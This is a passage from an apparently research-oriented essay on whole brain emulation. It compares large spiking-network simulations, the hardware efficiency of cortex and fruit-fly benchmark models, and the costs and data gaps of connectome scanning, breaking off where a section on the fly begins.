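Golosio and colleagues extrapolated from smaller runs on other computers to a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. This network often appears in lists of brain simulations. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that the researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had shown that a network of this size could run on the machine, which is a stronger claim than their own paper makes.

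The largest network they ran had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses and used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. It was a benchmark of point neurons with random wiring and fixed synapses, and each neuron fired about eight times per second. The projected network would have almost 40 times as many synapses.

The rules for using Leonardo prevented larger runs, so the team estimated what larger networks would need. Four GPUs each built only the share of the network that they would hold in a much bigger machine, without simulating any activity. This shows how much memory each GPU needs and how long the network takes to build, but not how fast it would run. By these estimates, all of Leonardo could hold a network with 35 trillion connections.

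Meeting the projection would still be a big advance for Jülich's software. In JARA's *Ready for Exascale*, Markus Diesmann, who leads the work, says the software had been able since 2014 to simulate about 1% of the brain's neurons with all their connections. NVIDIA's 2026 article *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes four showcase projects. One maps brain tissue from images, but none simulates spikes at this scale.

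Golosio and colleagues did report a speed for a smaller and more realistic model of 32 areas of the macaque cortex involved in vision. The model represents each area by one square millimetre of cortex and has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. The connections between areas are based on experiments that traced fibres in monkeys. On 32 GPUs, the software took 55 seconds to build the network and about 15 seconds to simulate each second of activity.

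The team compared their results with those from an earlier version of the software, and the two agreed on the neurons' firing rates, the regularity of their spikes and the correlations between them. This is a good test of the new program, but it can't show whether the model behaves like a monkey's brain.

### A detailed mouse cortex and a simple human brain

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The macaque model had nearly as many synapses and needed only 32 GPUs, but it used point neurons, whereas the mouse neurons were compartment models with realistic branching shapes.

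Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, says the model covers 86 connected regions and draws on the institute's databases of cell types and connections. The team simulated the cortex at rest. Dueweke gives neither a real-time factor nor any comparison with recordings from mice. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called the simulation a technical feat but "only the first step".

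In the Allen Institute's earlier model of visual cortex, each compartment neuron took about 28 core-seconds of computing per simulated second. At that rate, running a mouse cortex with 9 million such neurons in real time would take roughly 250 million similar cores, unless the software was more efficient.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) simulated nearly 10,000 times as many neurons, using the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which is among the simplest available. It ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. About 16 billion of the neurons belong to the cortex and the other 70 billion to the cerebellum, the brainstem and the structures beneath the cortex. The synapse total is between a third and just over half of AI Impacts' estimate.

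| | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | CerebroSim on LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | Many compartments | Leaky integrate-and-fire |
| Nodes | 145,728 | 18,432 |
| Peak speed of those nodes | About 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Speed achieved | 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (estimate) | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Speed achieved, per neuron | 8 × 10⁸ FLOP/s | 3 × 10⁵ FLOP/s |

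The mouse simulation did nearly 3,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron for each second the computer ran. The ratio per second of simulated brain activity could be quite different, because the two simulations may have run at different speeds. CerebroSim's main computation took about 48 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain activity it simulated, so readers can't calculate its real-time factor from their paper.

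CerebroSim gives a good measurement of memory use. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, or 2.7 petabytes. That is up to 27 bytes per synapse, more than three times the 8 bytes that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for a point-neuron model. For AI Impacts' estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses in the human brain, the same software would need roughly 5 to 8 petabytes. The 18,432 nodes of the full run have 10.6 petabytes, so they could probably hold a point-neuron network with as many synapses as a human brain.

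### Why most of the arithmetic goes unused

Each LineShine node can do 120.6 × 10¹² operations per second at its peak. CerebroSim's efficiency follows directly:

- Peak: 18,432 nodes × 120.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- Achieved: 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- Share of peak: 1.1%

The mouse simulation did a little better, with about 1.5% of the peak speed of its Fugaku nodes.

Processors reach their peak speed when they do a lot of arithmetic on data that sit close together in memory. Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic, but the program has to look up the firing neuron's synapses and change the state of every neuron they lead to. CerebroSim stores each neuron's outgoing synapses together, but the receiving neurons are scattered across memory. Only a small fraction of synapses are active at any step, so the processor can't easily predict which data it will need next.

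A LineShine node can fetch about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must do about 15 operations on every byte. In the simplest synapse model, delivering a spike takes only one operation, but the processor might have to read about 24 bytes, based on the synapses simulated on the K computer. At that rate the node would reach only about 0.3% of its peak speed, even if the data arrived in perfect order. Updating the neurons takes more arithmetic per byte, which is presumably why the overall figure is higher.

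Sending spikes also uses the links between nodes inefficiently. Each CerebroSim process (a separately running copy of the program) has to send messages averaging 357 bytes to about 19,000 others. The links work best with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, and Feng and colleagues calculate that CerebroSim's smaller messages would use only about 4.4% of the available bandwidth.

The program gets around much of this problem by exploiting the brain's slow signalling. A spike takes time to travel along a fibre, and the average delay in the model is about 76 time steps, so the program can bundle spikes heading in the same direction and send them while it is still computing. This made the whole application 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as standard methods, in which every process receives many messages and discards most of them.

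Other changes made spike delivery within a node faster. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, can cause errors if they update the same neuron at once, so programs usually make them wait for one another. CerebroSim assigns each neuron to a single thread, so no waiting is necessary. Placing the synapses and their index in the fastest memory also helped, as did loading the next synapse while the processor worked on the current one. Loading further ahead made the program slower because many of the synapses it fetched were idle.

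The team also reduced memory use. In a test on 0.78% of the brain, a more compact index cut it to 65% of the original amount, and regenerating synapses instead of storing them cut it to 21.8%.

Even with these improvements, the simulation reached only 1.1% of peak. Feng and colleagues report 91% "weak-scaling efficiency", a separate measure of how well performance holds up when the machine and the network grow together. A run on 144 nodes reached 0.21 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 1.2% of those nodes' peak. Since the small run was almost as inefficient as the large one, most of the loss probably comes from memory access inside each node rather than from the size of the machine.

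At the same 1.1% of peak, El Capitan would deliver about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, rather than the 1.74 × 10¹⁸ that looked sufficient to simulate a human brain in real time. A brain made of the neurons in Zanichelli and colleagues' scenarios needs 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so it would run roughly 1.5 to 16 times slower than real time. Simulations of more detailed neurons might use a larger share of peak, because they need more arithmetic for each spike.

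The simulation needed LineShine's memory and the links between its nodes, so 99% of the machine was not wasted. A computer with less arithmetic capacity and the same memory system might have run the simulation just as fast. A designer who wanted to simulate brains cheaply would therefore spend less on processors and more on moving data.

### Is a network the size of a brain a model of the brain?

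Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny, a University of Sussex professor, who accepts that researchers may be able to run simulations the size of a brain but says "we can't make simulations of the brain".

CerebroSim's wiring is based on the likelihood that one small block of brain tissue connects to another, estimated from MRI scans. A block of cortex in the model contains nearly 900,000 neurons, and a block elsewhere contains about 46 million, so the scans can't show which neuron connects to which. The synapses have random strengths and delays. They never change, so the network can't learn, and random background spikes replace signals from eyes or ears.

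To compare CerebroSim with biology, Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" and an "epileptic" version of the model. They describe the epileptic version as more irregular and less stable, as one would expect, but they didn't test either version against recordings from people. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking models and functional MRI signals. They left out learning because they thought there was too little evidence to set its details across a whole brain.

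Seung's complaint about the 2009 simulations therefore still applies to much of this work. A connectome alone wouldn't fully answer it. He points out that biologists had the roundworm's wiring diagram for years but couldn't simulate its whole nervous system, because they lacked good models of its neurons and didn't know which synapses were excitatory.

The teams mostly don't claim to have built a brain. Feng and colleagues want to study disorders such as epilepsy by changing the model and watching what happens, and hope later versions will help screen drugs. The Allen Institute's researchers want to see how seizures and damage from Alzheimer's disease spread through a network. Diesmann makes the more basic argument that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". If he is right, researchers can't learn everything they need from a small piece of cortex, so it makes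 sense to build big networks before the data are good enough to wire them correctly.

The shortage of data is severe. Feng and colleagues say that no existing method records individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together. A Stanford initiative announced in November 2026 aims to build a digital twin of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin will be feasible or useful.

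Nowotny's objection matters less for hardware estimates, because a computer has to keep track of 100 trillion synapses whether their pattern comes from a connectome or a random number generator. Real wiring would make some things harder, since a program can't regenerate a particular person's synapses from a formula and has to store them all. But Golosio and colleagues expect realistic wiring to run faster than random wiring if the software places it well, because most real connections are short and neighbouring neurons could share a node.

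Wang and Aimone expect that adding the missing biology (learning, random variation at synapses and realistic dendrites) could push the computing needed far beyond what conventional supercomputers offer. They suspect that neurons would then take more computing than synapses, the reverse of today. They also want simulations that run much faster than real time, because many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months.

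## How much more efficient do brain simulations become after they first work?

Better software has made the same brain model run roughly 1.4 to 10 times more efficiently on the same kind of chip. Machines better suited to the task have used about 1.5 to 6 times less energy than a good GPU. Dropping biological detail can cut the computing needed by a factor of thousands, but that changes the model. One very effective way of saving memory won't work on a scanned brain.

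Most of the evidence comes from two models, one of a patch of cortex and one of a fruit fly's brain, that several groups have run on different machines. Comparing runs of the same model is the only clean way to measure how wasteful early software and hardware were, because when two simulations contain different biology, the one that needs less computing may simply include less detail.

### One square millimetre of cortex

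In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, or about 3,900 per neuron, which is realistic. The wiring is random, based on measurements in rats and cats.

At first, simulating one second of the model's activity took several minutes. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the model then became a standard test for brain simulators. A new version counts only if it matches the reference version's firing rates, the irregularity of its spikes and the correlations between its neurons.

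The real-time factor alone is a poor guide to hardware overhead, because a team can often lower it by adding machines. Energy per synaptic event, the energy used each time a spike reaches a synapse, is a better guide. In the table, NEST runs on ordinary processors, and GeNN and NEST GPU run on graphics processors. SpiNNaker is a brain-inspired computer from Manchester with many small, low-power cores. FPGAs are chips with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

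The figures up to 2023 come from Senk and colleagues. The later ones come from *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) and *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026).

| Year | System | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST, 12 nodes | 2.5 | 9,900 |
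| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | GeNN, one V100 GPU | 1.8 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 600 |
| 2021 | NEST GPU, one RTX 2080 Ti | 1.06 | 250 |
| 2021 | GeNN, one Titan RTX | 0.70 | Not given |
| 2022 | NEST, 2 nodes | 0.53 | 480 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, several hundred FPGAs | 0.25 | 284 |
| 2023 | NEST GPU, one RTX 4090 | 0.39 | 104 |
| 2023 | GeNN, one RTX 4090 | 0.27 | 74 |
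| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 48 |
| 2024 | One Agilex 7 FPGA | 0.79 | 21 |
| 2026 | NeuroRing, 2 FPGAs | 0.83 | 73 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore machine-learning chips | 0.044 | 13 |

The energy figures are rough. Both 2026 figures leave out the host computer, while most of the earlier ones include all the power drawn from the wall. Al Hafiz and Podobas list 783 nanojoules for the IBM machine, but Senk and colleagues measured it again and got 284 nanojoules.

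### Better code or newer chips?

SpiNNaker provides the best measurement of the speedup from better code, because the chip stayed the same. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* describes the first full-scale run of the model, which had to go 20 times slower than real time. A year later, in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) ran the model in real time.

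In the original version, each core updated 80 neurons and also processed every spike sent to them. Some cores received over 300 messages in a single 0.1-millisecond step, mostly from cores that simulated input from the rest of the brain. Additional cores held spikes with long delays before sending them on. The starting voltages were also badly chosen, so the network produced more than 4,000 spikes in the first step, compared with about 25 in a typical later step.

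Rhodes and colleagues had some cores update neurons while others processed spikes, and they chose better starting voltages. The new version used twice as many boards, and each board did about ten times as much work. Energy per synaptic event fell by a factor of seven by Senk and colleagues' figures, or about ten by Rhodes and colleagues'.

This is the kind of waste that the overhead argument predicts for early software. It may be an unusually large example, though, because SpiNNaker's designers had planned for 1-millisecond steps and the cortex model needs 0.1-millisecond steps. According to *Building on models*, the old software also took hours to initialise the network for a few minutes of simulation.

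Code has made less difference on GPUs. On the same RTX 4090, GeNN ran the model 1.4 times as fast as NEST GPU. GeNN also became 2.6 times faster between the 2018 run in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (Knight and Nowotny, 2018) and the 2021 run. Those runs used different cards made with the same 12-nanometre process, so smaller transistors don't explain the gain, but other differences between the cards might.

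NEST improved more than this on ordinary processors, mostly because the processors themselves improved. The fastest run of 2018 used about 30 node-seconds (nodes multiplied by running time) for each simulated second, and the fastest run of 2022 used about one. Between those runs, the chips went from a 22-nanometre process to a 7-nanometre one. Senk and colleagues find that the real-time factor on processors and GPUs is roughly proportional to the square of the process size, which implies a tenfold gain. Better code and everything else would then account for the remaining factor of about three. This split is only approximate, partly because the same runs helped to establish the trend.

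Gains from newer general-purpose chips shouldn't count toward the overhead. Those chips would speed up an inefficient program too, and any forecast that assumes computing keeps getting cheaper already includes these gains.

### Moving the model to a more suitable machine

Schöfmann and colleagues kept the whole cortex model in fast memory beside the cores, which reduced the time processors spend waiting for data. A Graphcore chip has 1,472 cores with 624 kilobytes of this memory each, and four chips are just enough to hold the model at about 7 bytes per synapse.

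The team sorted the neurons into source groups and target groups. Each core stores only the synapses that run from one source group to one target group. When neurons in a source group fire, their ID numbers go to the cores that hold that group's outgoing synapses. Each core works out the effects on its target group, and the cores then add their results together.

Sixteen source groups worked best. With more groups, the synapses that need updating are spread less evenly across the cores, and because the cores work in lockstep, the others have to wait for the busiest one.

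This version ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips. It was slower on eight chips, reaching at most 15.6 times real time, presumably because the cores had to exchange spikes across more chips.

The record looks less impressive as a saving in hardware. Four Graphcore chips used 0.18 chip-seconds per simulated second, while a single RTX 4090 running GeNN used 0.27. The Graphcore chips used about a sixth as much energy as the GPU, but their figure covers only the chips, while the GPU's covers the whole workstation. The neuroAIx energy figure, which includes circuit boards and external memory, is about two-thirds of the GPU's.

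Fast memory is also scarce. At 75 million synapses per chip, a human brain with 180 to 320 trillion synapses would need 2.4 to 4.3 million Graphcore chips. A machine that stores most synapses in ordinary memory would need far fewer chips, but it would lose much of the speed.

Senk and colleagues want the cortex model to run 100 times faster than real time, so that researchers can study learning over hours or days. At that speed, each step must finish within one microsecond. GeNN launches four separate GPU tasks per step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so GeNN can't run much more than 10 times faster than real time, however fast the arithmetic becomes.

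### The fruit fly's brain

A connectome's uneven wiring makes it a harder test than the cortex model in one respect. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly brain, built entirely from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and using the wiring from the FlyWire connectome. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that the model has 127,400 neurons, though others put the number nearer 140,000. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), the model's one free parameter is the strength of a synapse. Shiu's team set it so that the taste of sugar would activate a neuron that moves the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

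Shiu's model runs in Brian 2, a general-purpose simulator for conventional computers. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues moved it to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for spiking networks. They timed both versions on the sugar experiment and with all the neurons firing at various background rates.

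| Average firing rate (spikes per second) | Brian 2 (seconds per simulated second) | Loihi 2 (seconds per simulated second) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 4.4 | 0.054 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.19 | 54 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.46 | 22 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

Loihi 2 slows down as the neurons fire more often, while Brian 2's run time barely changes. AI Impacts estimates that neurons in the human brain fire 0.1 to 2 times per second, the range in which Loihi 2 performs best. Wang and colleagues' headline speed-up of about 350-fold comes from a version with 1-millisecond time steps, but the speed-ups in the table use the original 0.1-millisecond steps.

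Even a speed-up of 82 times overstates what the chips contributed. STACS, another simulator for conventional computers, ran the sugar experiment in 2.7 seconds, so the chips were only about 49 times faster than STACS. The comparison is also between 12 specialised chips and an unspecified amount of ordinary hardware, so it measures speed, not how much hardware the chips save.

A newer simulation needs much less hardware. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) used a single low-cost FPGA to simulate a different fly connectome, which covers the nerve cord as well as the brain and has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. The simulation ran faster than real time on average (a real-time factor of 0.87), but fell slightly behind when the simulated fly was shown a completely white image. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a single GPU can also simulate a nervous system of this size.

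Researchers don't always use the fastest version. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reused Shiu's equations in October 2026 and ran them in Brian 2. For a small brain, familiar software may save a researcher more time than a faster simulation would.

### Recomputing synapses instead of storing them

In 2021 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny published procedural connectivity, a way to simulate a large network without storing its synapses. It relies on the way computers generate random numbers. The program calculates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

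The program can therefore generate each neuron's outgoing synapses from a seed and a few rules, such as how likely one type of cell is to connect to another. When the neuron fires, the GPU generates the list of target neurons and synapse strengths, delivers the spike and discards the list. The same seed produces the same list each time the neuron fires.

This saves a lot of memory. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Knight and Nowotny say that a stored synapse typically takes at least 32 bits. At that size, the 24.2 billion synapses in the model of macaque visual cortex would need about 97 gigabytes. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* reports that one high-end GPU using the method outperformed a cluster of ordinary processors on this model. The IBM machine in the table also used a version of the method, and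 CerebroSim used it to cut memory use to about a fifth in a small test.

The method works because the modeller can accept any random network with the right statistics. But Ye points out that a program that runs a connectome has to store every connection explicitly.

Some compression is still possible. At 37 bits per target, a human brain's list of targets would fill 0.8 to 1.5 petabytes. If every target were among the million nearest neurons, 20 bits per target would be enough, which would nearly halve the total. That saving would be useful, but much smaller than the saving from replacing the whole list with a seed.

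Learning causes a similar problem even in a random network. Once experience has changed a synapse, the seed no longer gives the right strength, and the program has to store the new one. Senk and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark. The cortex model passes all its correlation tests even if every synapse of a given type has exactly the same strength, so a team could get an excellent speed result with a simulator that cannot represent learning.

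### Simplifying a model that already works

Once a detailed model works, researchers can fit a simpler one to its outputs, as David Beniaguev and colleagues did with artificial networks, and then test the simpler model on new inputs. The drawback for a first emulation is that someone has to run the detailed model before a simpler one can be fitted to it.

The 7,700-fold difference between the two versions of the mouse visual cortex model suggests that the saving could be large, although the Allen Institute didn't fit one version to the other.

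The simplifications that researchers have tried on the fly models save much less, but their errors are easier to see:

| Simplification | Saving | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Merging all synapses between the same two neurons | 50 million synapses become 15 million connections | None, as long as the synapses have equal delays and never change |
| Steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1 (Wang and colleagues) | 4.3 times faster in the sugar experiment, 1.2 times at 40 spikes per second | Firing rates stay broadly similar |
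| 24 bits per neuron instead of 41 (Ye) | 38% fewer blocks of on-chip memory | Firing rates change by less than 0.25 spikes per second, but only 42% of spikes match exactly |

A simplification that works in one model may not work in another. Time steps of 1 millisecond were good enough to simulate the fly's response to sugar, but they are too coarse for the cortex model.

The choice of test also matters. Ye tested the simulated fly by showing it 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits and training a simple program to guess each digit from the activity of 554 neurons. The 24-bit version in the table gave the same answers as the original every time. A cruder 24-bit version lost 63% of the spikes, and its activity had little in common with the original's, but it got slightly more digits right (87.8% against 86.9%).

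The cruder version is good enough for recognising digits but useless as an emulation of that fly, and you can't tell this from the score alone. Similarly, a human emulation might pass conversation or memory tests and still be a poor emulation of the person.

### What specialised chips fix in silicon

A chip designed for spiking networks saves energy partly because its designers chose the neuron and synapse models in advance. IBM's TrueNorth allows each neuron only 256 inputs. A neuron in the cortex model has about 3,900, and one neuron in the fly brain has 10,356.

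The most extreme design is BrainScaleS-1, from Heidelberg, which uses a physical circuit to imitate each neuron. It runs 10,000 times faster than biology and uses less than 12 nanojoules per synaptic event. But a whole wafer has only 43 million synapses, so modellers had to shrink the cortex model to fit. They also had to replace the model's synapse equations with the kind built into the hardware.

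Loihi 2 is more flexible because users can program the neurons, but its limits still affected the fly brain simulation. Wang and colleagues stored synaptic strengths as 9-bit numbers, so they had to cap the strengths of 1,091 of the 15 million connections. Although this changed only 0.007% of the connections, it visibly raised the firing rates of some neurons.

Memory was a bigger problem, since each core has just 128 kilobytes for synapses. Many of a neuron's inputs have the same strength, so Wang and colleagues let those inputs share one entry. The longest list for any neuron shrank from 10,356 entries to 165, and the whole connectome fitted on 12 chips. Without sharing, it needed 20 chips, and the team had to remove some of the connections. Sharing is possible only because the synapses never change. If the fly could learn, two inputs that started out equal might need separate entries.

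The builders of a first emulation wouldn't yet know which details matter, so a programmable machine would be safer than a chip that can't represent some of them. SpiNNaker's designers guessed wrong about the time step, but better software largely made up for it. Changing the model on a Graphcore chip means recompiling the code, which takes seconds, whereas an FPGA may need a new circuit design. The Graphcore chip was made for machine learning, yet it currently holds the speed record for the full cortex model, which suggests that early builders wouldn't give up much speed by using programmable machines.

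Better specialised chips may still come. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker 2 to be about ten times as energy-efficient as the original. The gains in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), such as using 18 times less energy than a GPU to run a language model, are for machine learning, which makes different demands on memory than brain simulation does. There is room for improvement, since by Senk and colleagues' figures a real brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event, and the Graphcore chips use 17,000 to 700,000 times as much.

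### Why the gains can't simply be multiplied

| Source of the gain | Measured size | Could an emulation of a scanned brain use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better code on the same or similar chips | 1.4 to 10 times | Yes |
| Newer general-purpose chips | About 10 times from 22 to 7 nanometres | Yes, but it isn't part of the overhead |
| A more suitable machine than a good GPU | 1.5 to 6 times less energy | Yes, if the machine has enough memory |
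| Recomputing synapses | About 5 times less memory in CerebroSim's test | No |
| Coarser steps or numbers in point-neuron models | 1.2 to 4.3 times | Only if the errors turn out not to matter |
| Point neurons instead of compartments | About 7,700 times in mouse visual cortex | Nobody knows |

It would be badly wrong to estimate the overhead at about six million by multiplying a tenfold gain from code, Loihi 2's 82-fold speed-up and the 7,700-fold saving from point neurons. The Loihi figure already includes some better software, and it measures speed on a different amount of hardware.

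Speeding up one part of a simulation also helps less once another part takes most of the time. In the Graphcore run, updating the neurons takes the least time and delivering spikes takes the most, so simplifying the neurons further would hardly speed it up. A compartment model does thousands of times as much arithmetic per neuron, so faster spike delivery would barely reduce its total run time.

Some savings also depend on simplifications that an emulation might have to undo. Ye's design keeps its queue of waiting spikes small because every synapse has the same delay and a neuron that has just fired can't fire again until that delay has passed. The design would not work unchanged with realistic delays, which vary from one connection to another. An emulation that had to keep such details would need more computing to simulate them and would also lose some of the shortcuts that made the simple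 model fast.

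## Will the scan, the model or the computer be ready last?

The model will probably be ready last. The largest computer clusters built for artificial intelligence (AI) are probably already big enough to emulate a human brain with fairly simple neurons. But nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace its wiring, or turned a worm's wiring into a convincing digital worm. The order could change if an emulation has to include the chemistry inside cells, which could take thousands or even millions of times as much computing.

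An emulation needs a scan, a model and a computer, so it can't run until the last of them is ready. Suppose a big enough computer exists in 2045 but the model isn't ready until 2060. Computers will get cheaper in those fifteen years, so an emulation that needs extra hardware may arrive no later than an efficient one. Hardware overhead delays the first emulation mainly if the computer would be ready last anyway, or if the overhead is large enough to make it last.

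### What scans have cost so far

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. Both estimates cover everything from slicing the tissue to checking the finished map. The zebrafish figure isn't final, because the teams are still correcting their maps. But Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), also gives about $100 per neuron for fruit flies, which already have complete connectomes.

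Much of the money goes on proofreading. Software traces each neuron through a long stack of images, but it sometimes cuts one neuron in two or joins two together, and people have to find these mistakes. In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took about 11 hours of work, and by 2021 better software had reduced the proofreading to 19 minutes. Mouse neurons are bigger and have more branches. Schons says proofreading one can take 40 hours or more, and puts the price at about $1,000.

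Schons also describes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for the whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so proofreading would cost $100 to $300 per neuron, well below Schons's figure of $1,000.

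Schons now thinks that a mouse connectome would take about five years and cost $100 million, thanks to three new techniques:

- Expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells to about 20 times its original size. An ordinary light microscope can't separate things closer than about 200 nanometres, but after a twentyfold expansion it can resolve details of about 10 nanometres. Researchers can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.
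- Protein barcodes from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation. Each neuron makes its own combination of proteins, which show up as a distinct colour, so software can match pieces of the same neuron.
- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research that checks whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape. Schons says that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

An 80-fold reduction would cut Wellcome's figure for proofreading to $90–260 million. Imaging with electron microscopes would still cost $200–300 million, so the total could fall to $100 million only if expansion microscopy also made imaging much cheaper. Later in the essay, Schons says that a first mouse connectome would cost "in the low hundreds of millions", which fits these numbers better than $100 million does.

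| Connectome | Cost per neuron | Achieved or projected? |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | $16,500 | Achieved |
| Fruit fly and larval zebrafish | About $100 | Achieved for the fly; zebrafish proofreading continues |
| Mouse, proofreading only | About $1,000 | Current price, but only for a few neurons |
| Whole mouse brain (Wellcome, 2023) | $100 to $300 | Projected |
| Whole mouse brain (Schons, 2026) | About $1.40 | Projected |
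| Whole human brain for $1 billion | About $0.01 | A target |

No one has come close to testing the projections at full scale. Researchers have densely reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for later ones, at today's equipment prices. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, gives a similar figure for electron microscopes but only about $4 billion for expansion microscopy. The lower estimate relies on equipment that is both fast and sharp enough to trace neurons, and none exists yet. The best current method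 for tracing neurons in expanded tissue would take one microscope about 900,000 years. Another kind of microscope is 56 times faster, which would cut this to 16,000 years, but its images aren't sharp enough to trace neurons.

The cost per neuron fell about 165-fold between the 1986 worm work and the recent fly and zebrafish work. If it kept falling at that average pace, it would take about 33 years to fall from $100 to $1.20, at which a human scan would cost about $100 billion, and about 70 years to reach one cent. This estimate is crude because the animals differ and PATHFINDER may have sped up the decline. But it shows that the date of a human scan depends heavily on how much someone is willing to pay.

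### What four decades with the worm's wiring have shown

A connectome doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how easily each neuron responds or how either changes with experience. The worm is a good test of how much these gaps matter, because computing power doesn't limit its modellers. It has about 300 neurons, and Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes the objection that emulating anything bigger seems hopeless if nobody has built a convincing digital worm since 1986.

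The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, which volunteers and scientists started in 2011. Its digital worm can crawl, but its builders had electrical recordings for only a few of the real worm's ion channels and had to estimate the rest from other species. Signals also go from the simulated neurons to the simulated body but not back, so the digital worm can't respond to its surroundings.

BAAIWorm (2024) fixes the second problem and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards a chemical. It includes 136 neurons, and its builders checked five of their single-neuron models against recordings. They set the strengths of the synapses by searching for values that reproduced recorded brain activity, not by measuring them, and a different set of values might have reproduced it equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole-brain" only if it has at least 90% of the animal's neurons,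 so BAAIWorm, which has fewer than half, doesn't qualify.

Part of the difficulty is that the worm's neurons also communicate outside the connections on the map. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one by one while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

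Another approach is to learn from recordings of brain activity without modelling the mechanism. A team led by Quilee Simeon trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. Judging by how quickly the errors shrank as the team added data, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a functional model rather than an emulation.

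Researchers have failed to emulate the worm for four decades, but they have never had the data they needed. The best recordings cover half of the neurons in a worm that can't move and fewer than a third in one that can, because a crawling worm bends too much for software to keep track of its cells. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In 2023 one group proposed stimulating every neuron in turn and measuring the effects, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Until someone does this, nobody will know whether the attempts failed because the worm is hard to emulate or because the data were inadequate.

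The worm may also be a poor guide to other animals. Few of its neurons are thought to fire spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside the synapses.

### The fly does better, up to a point

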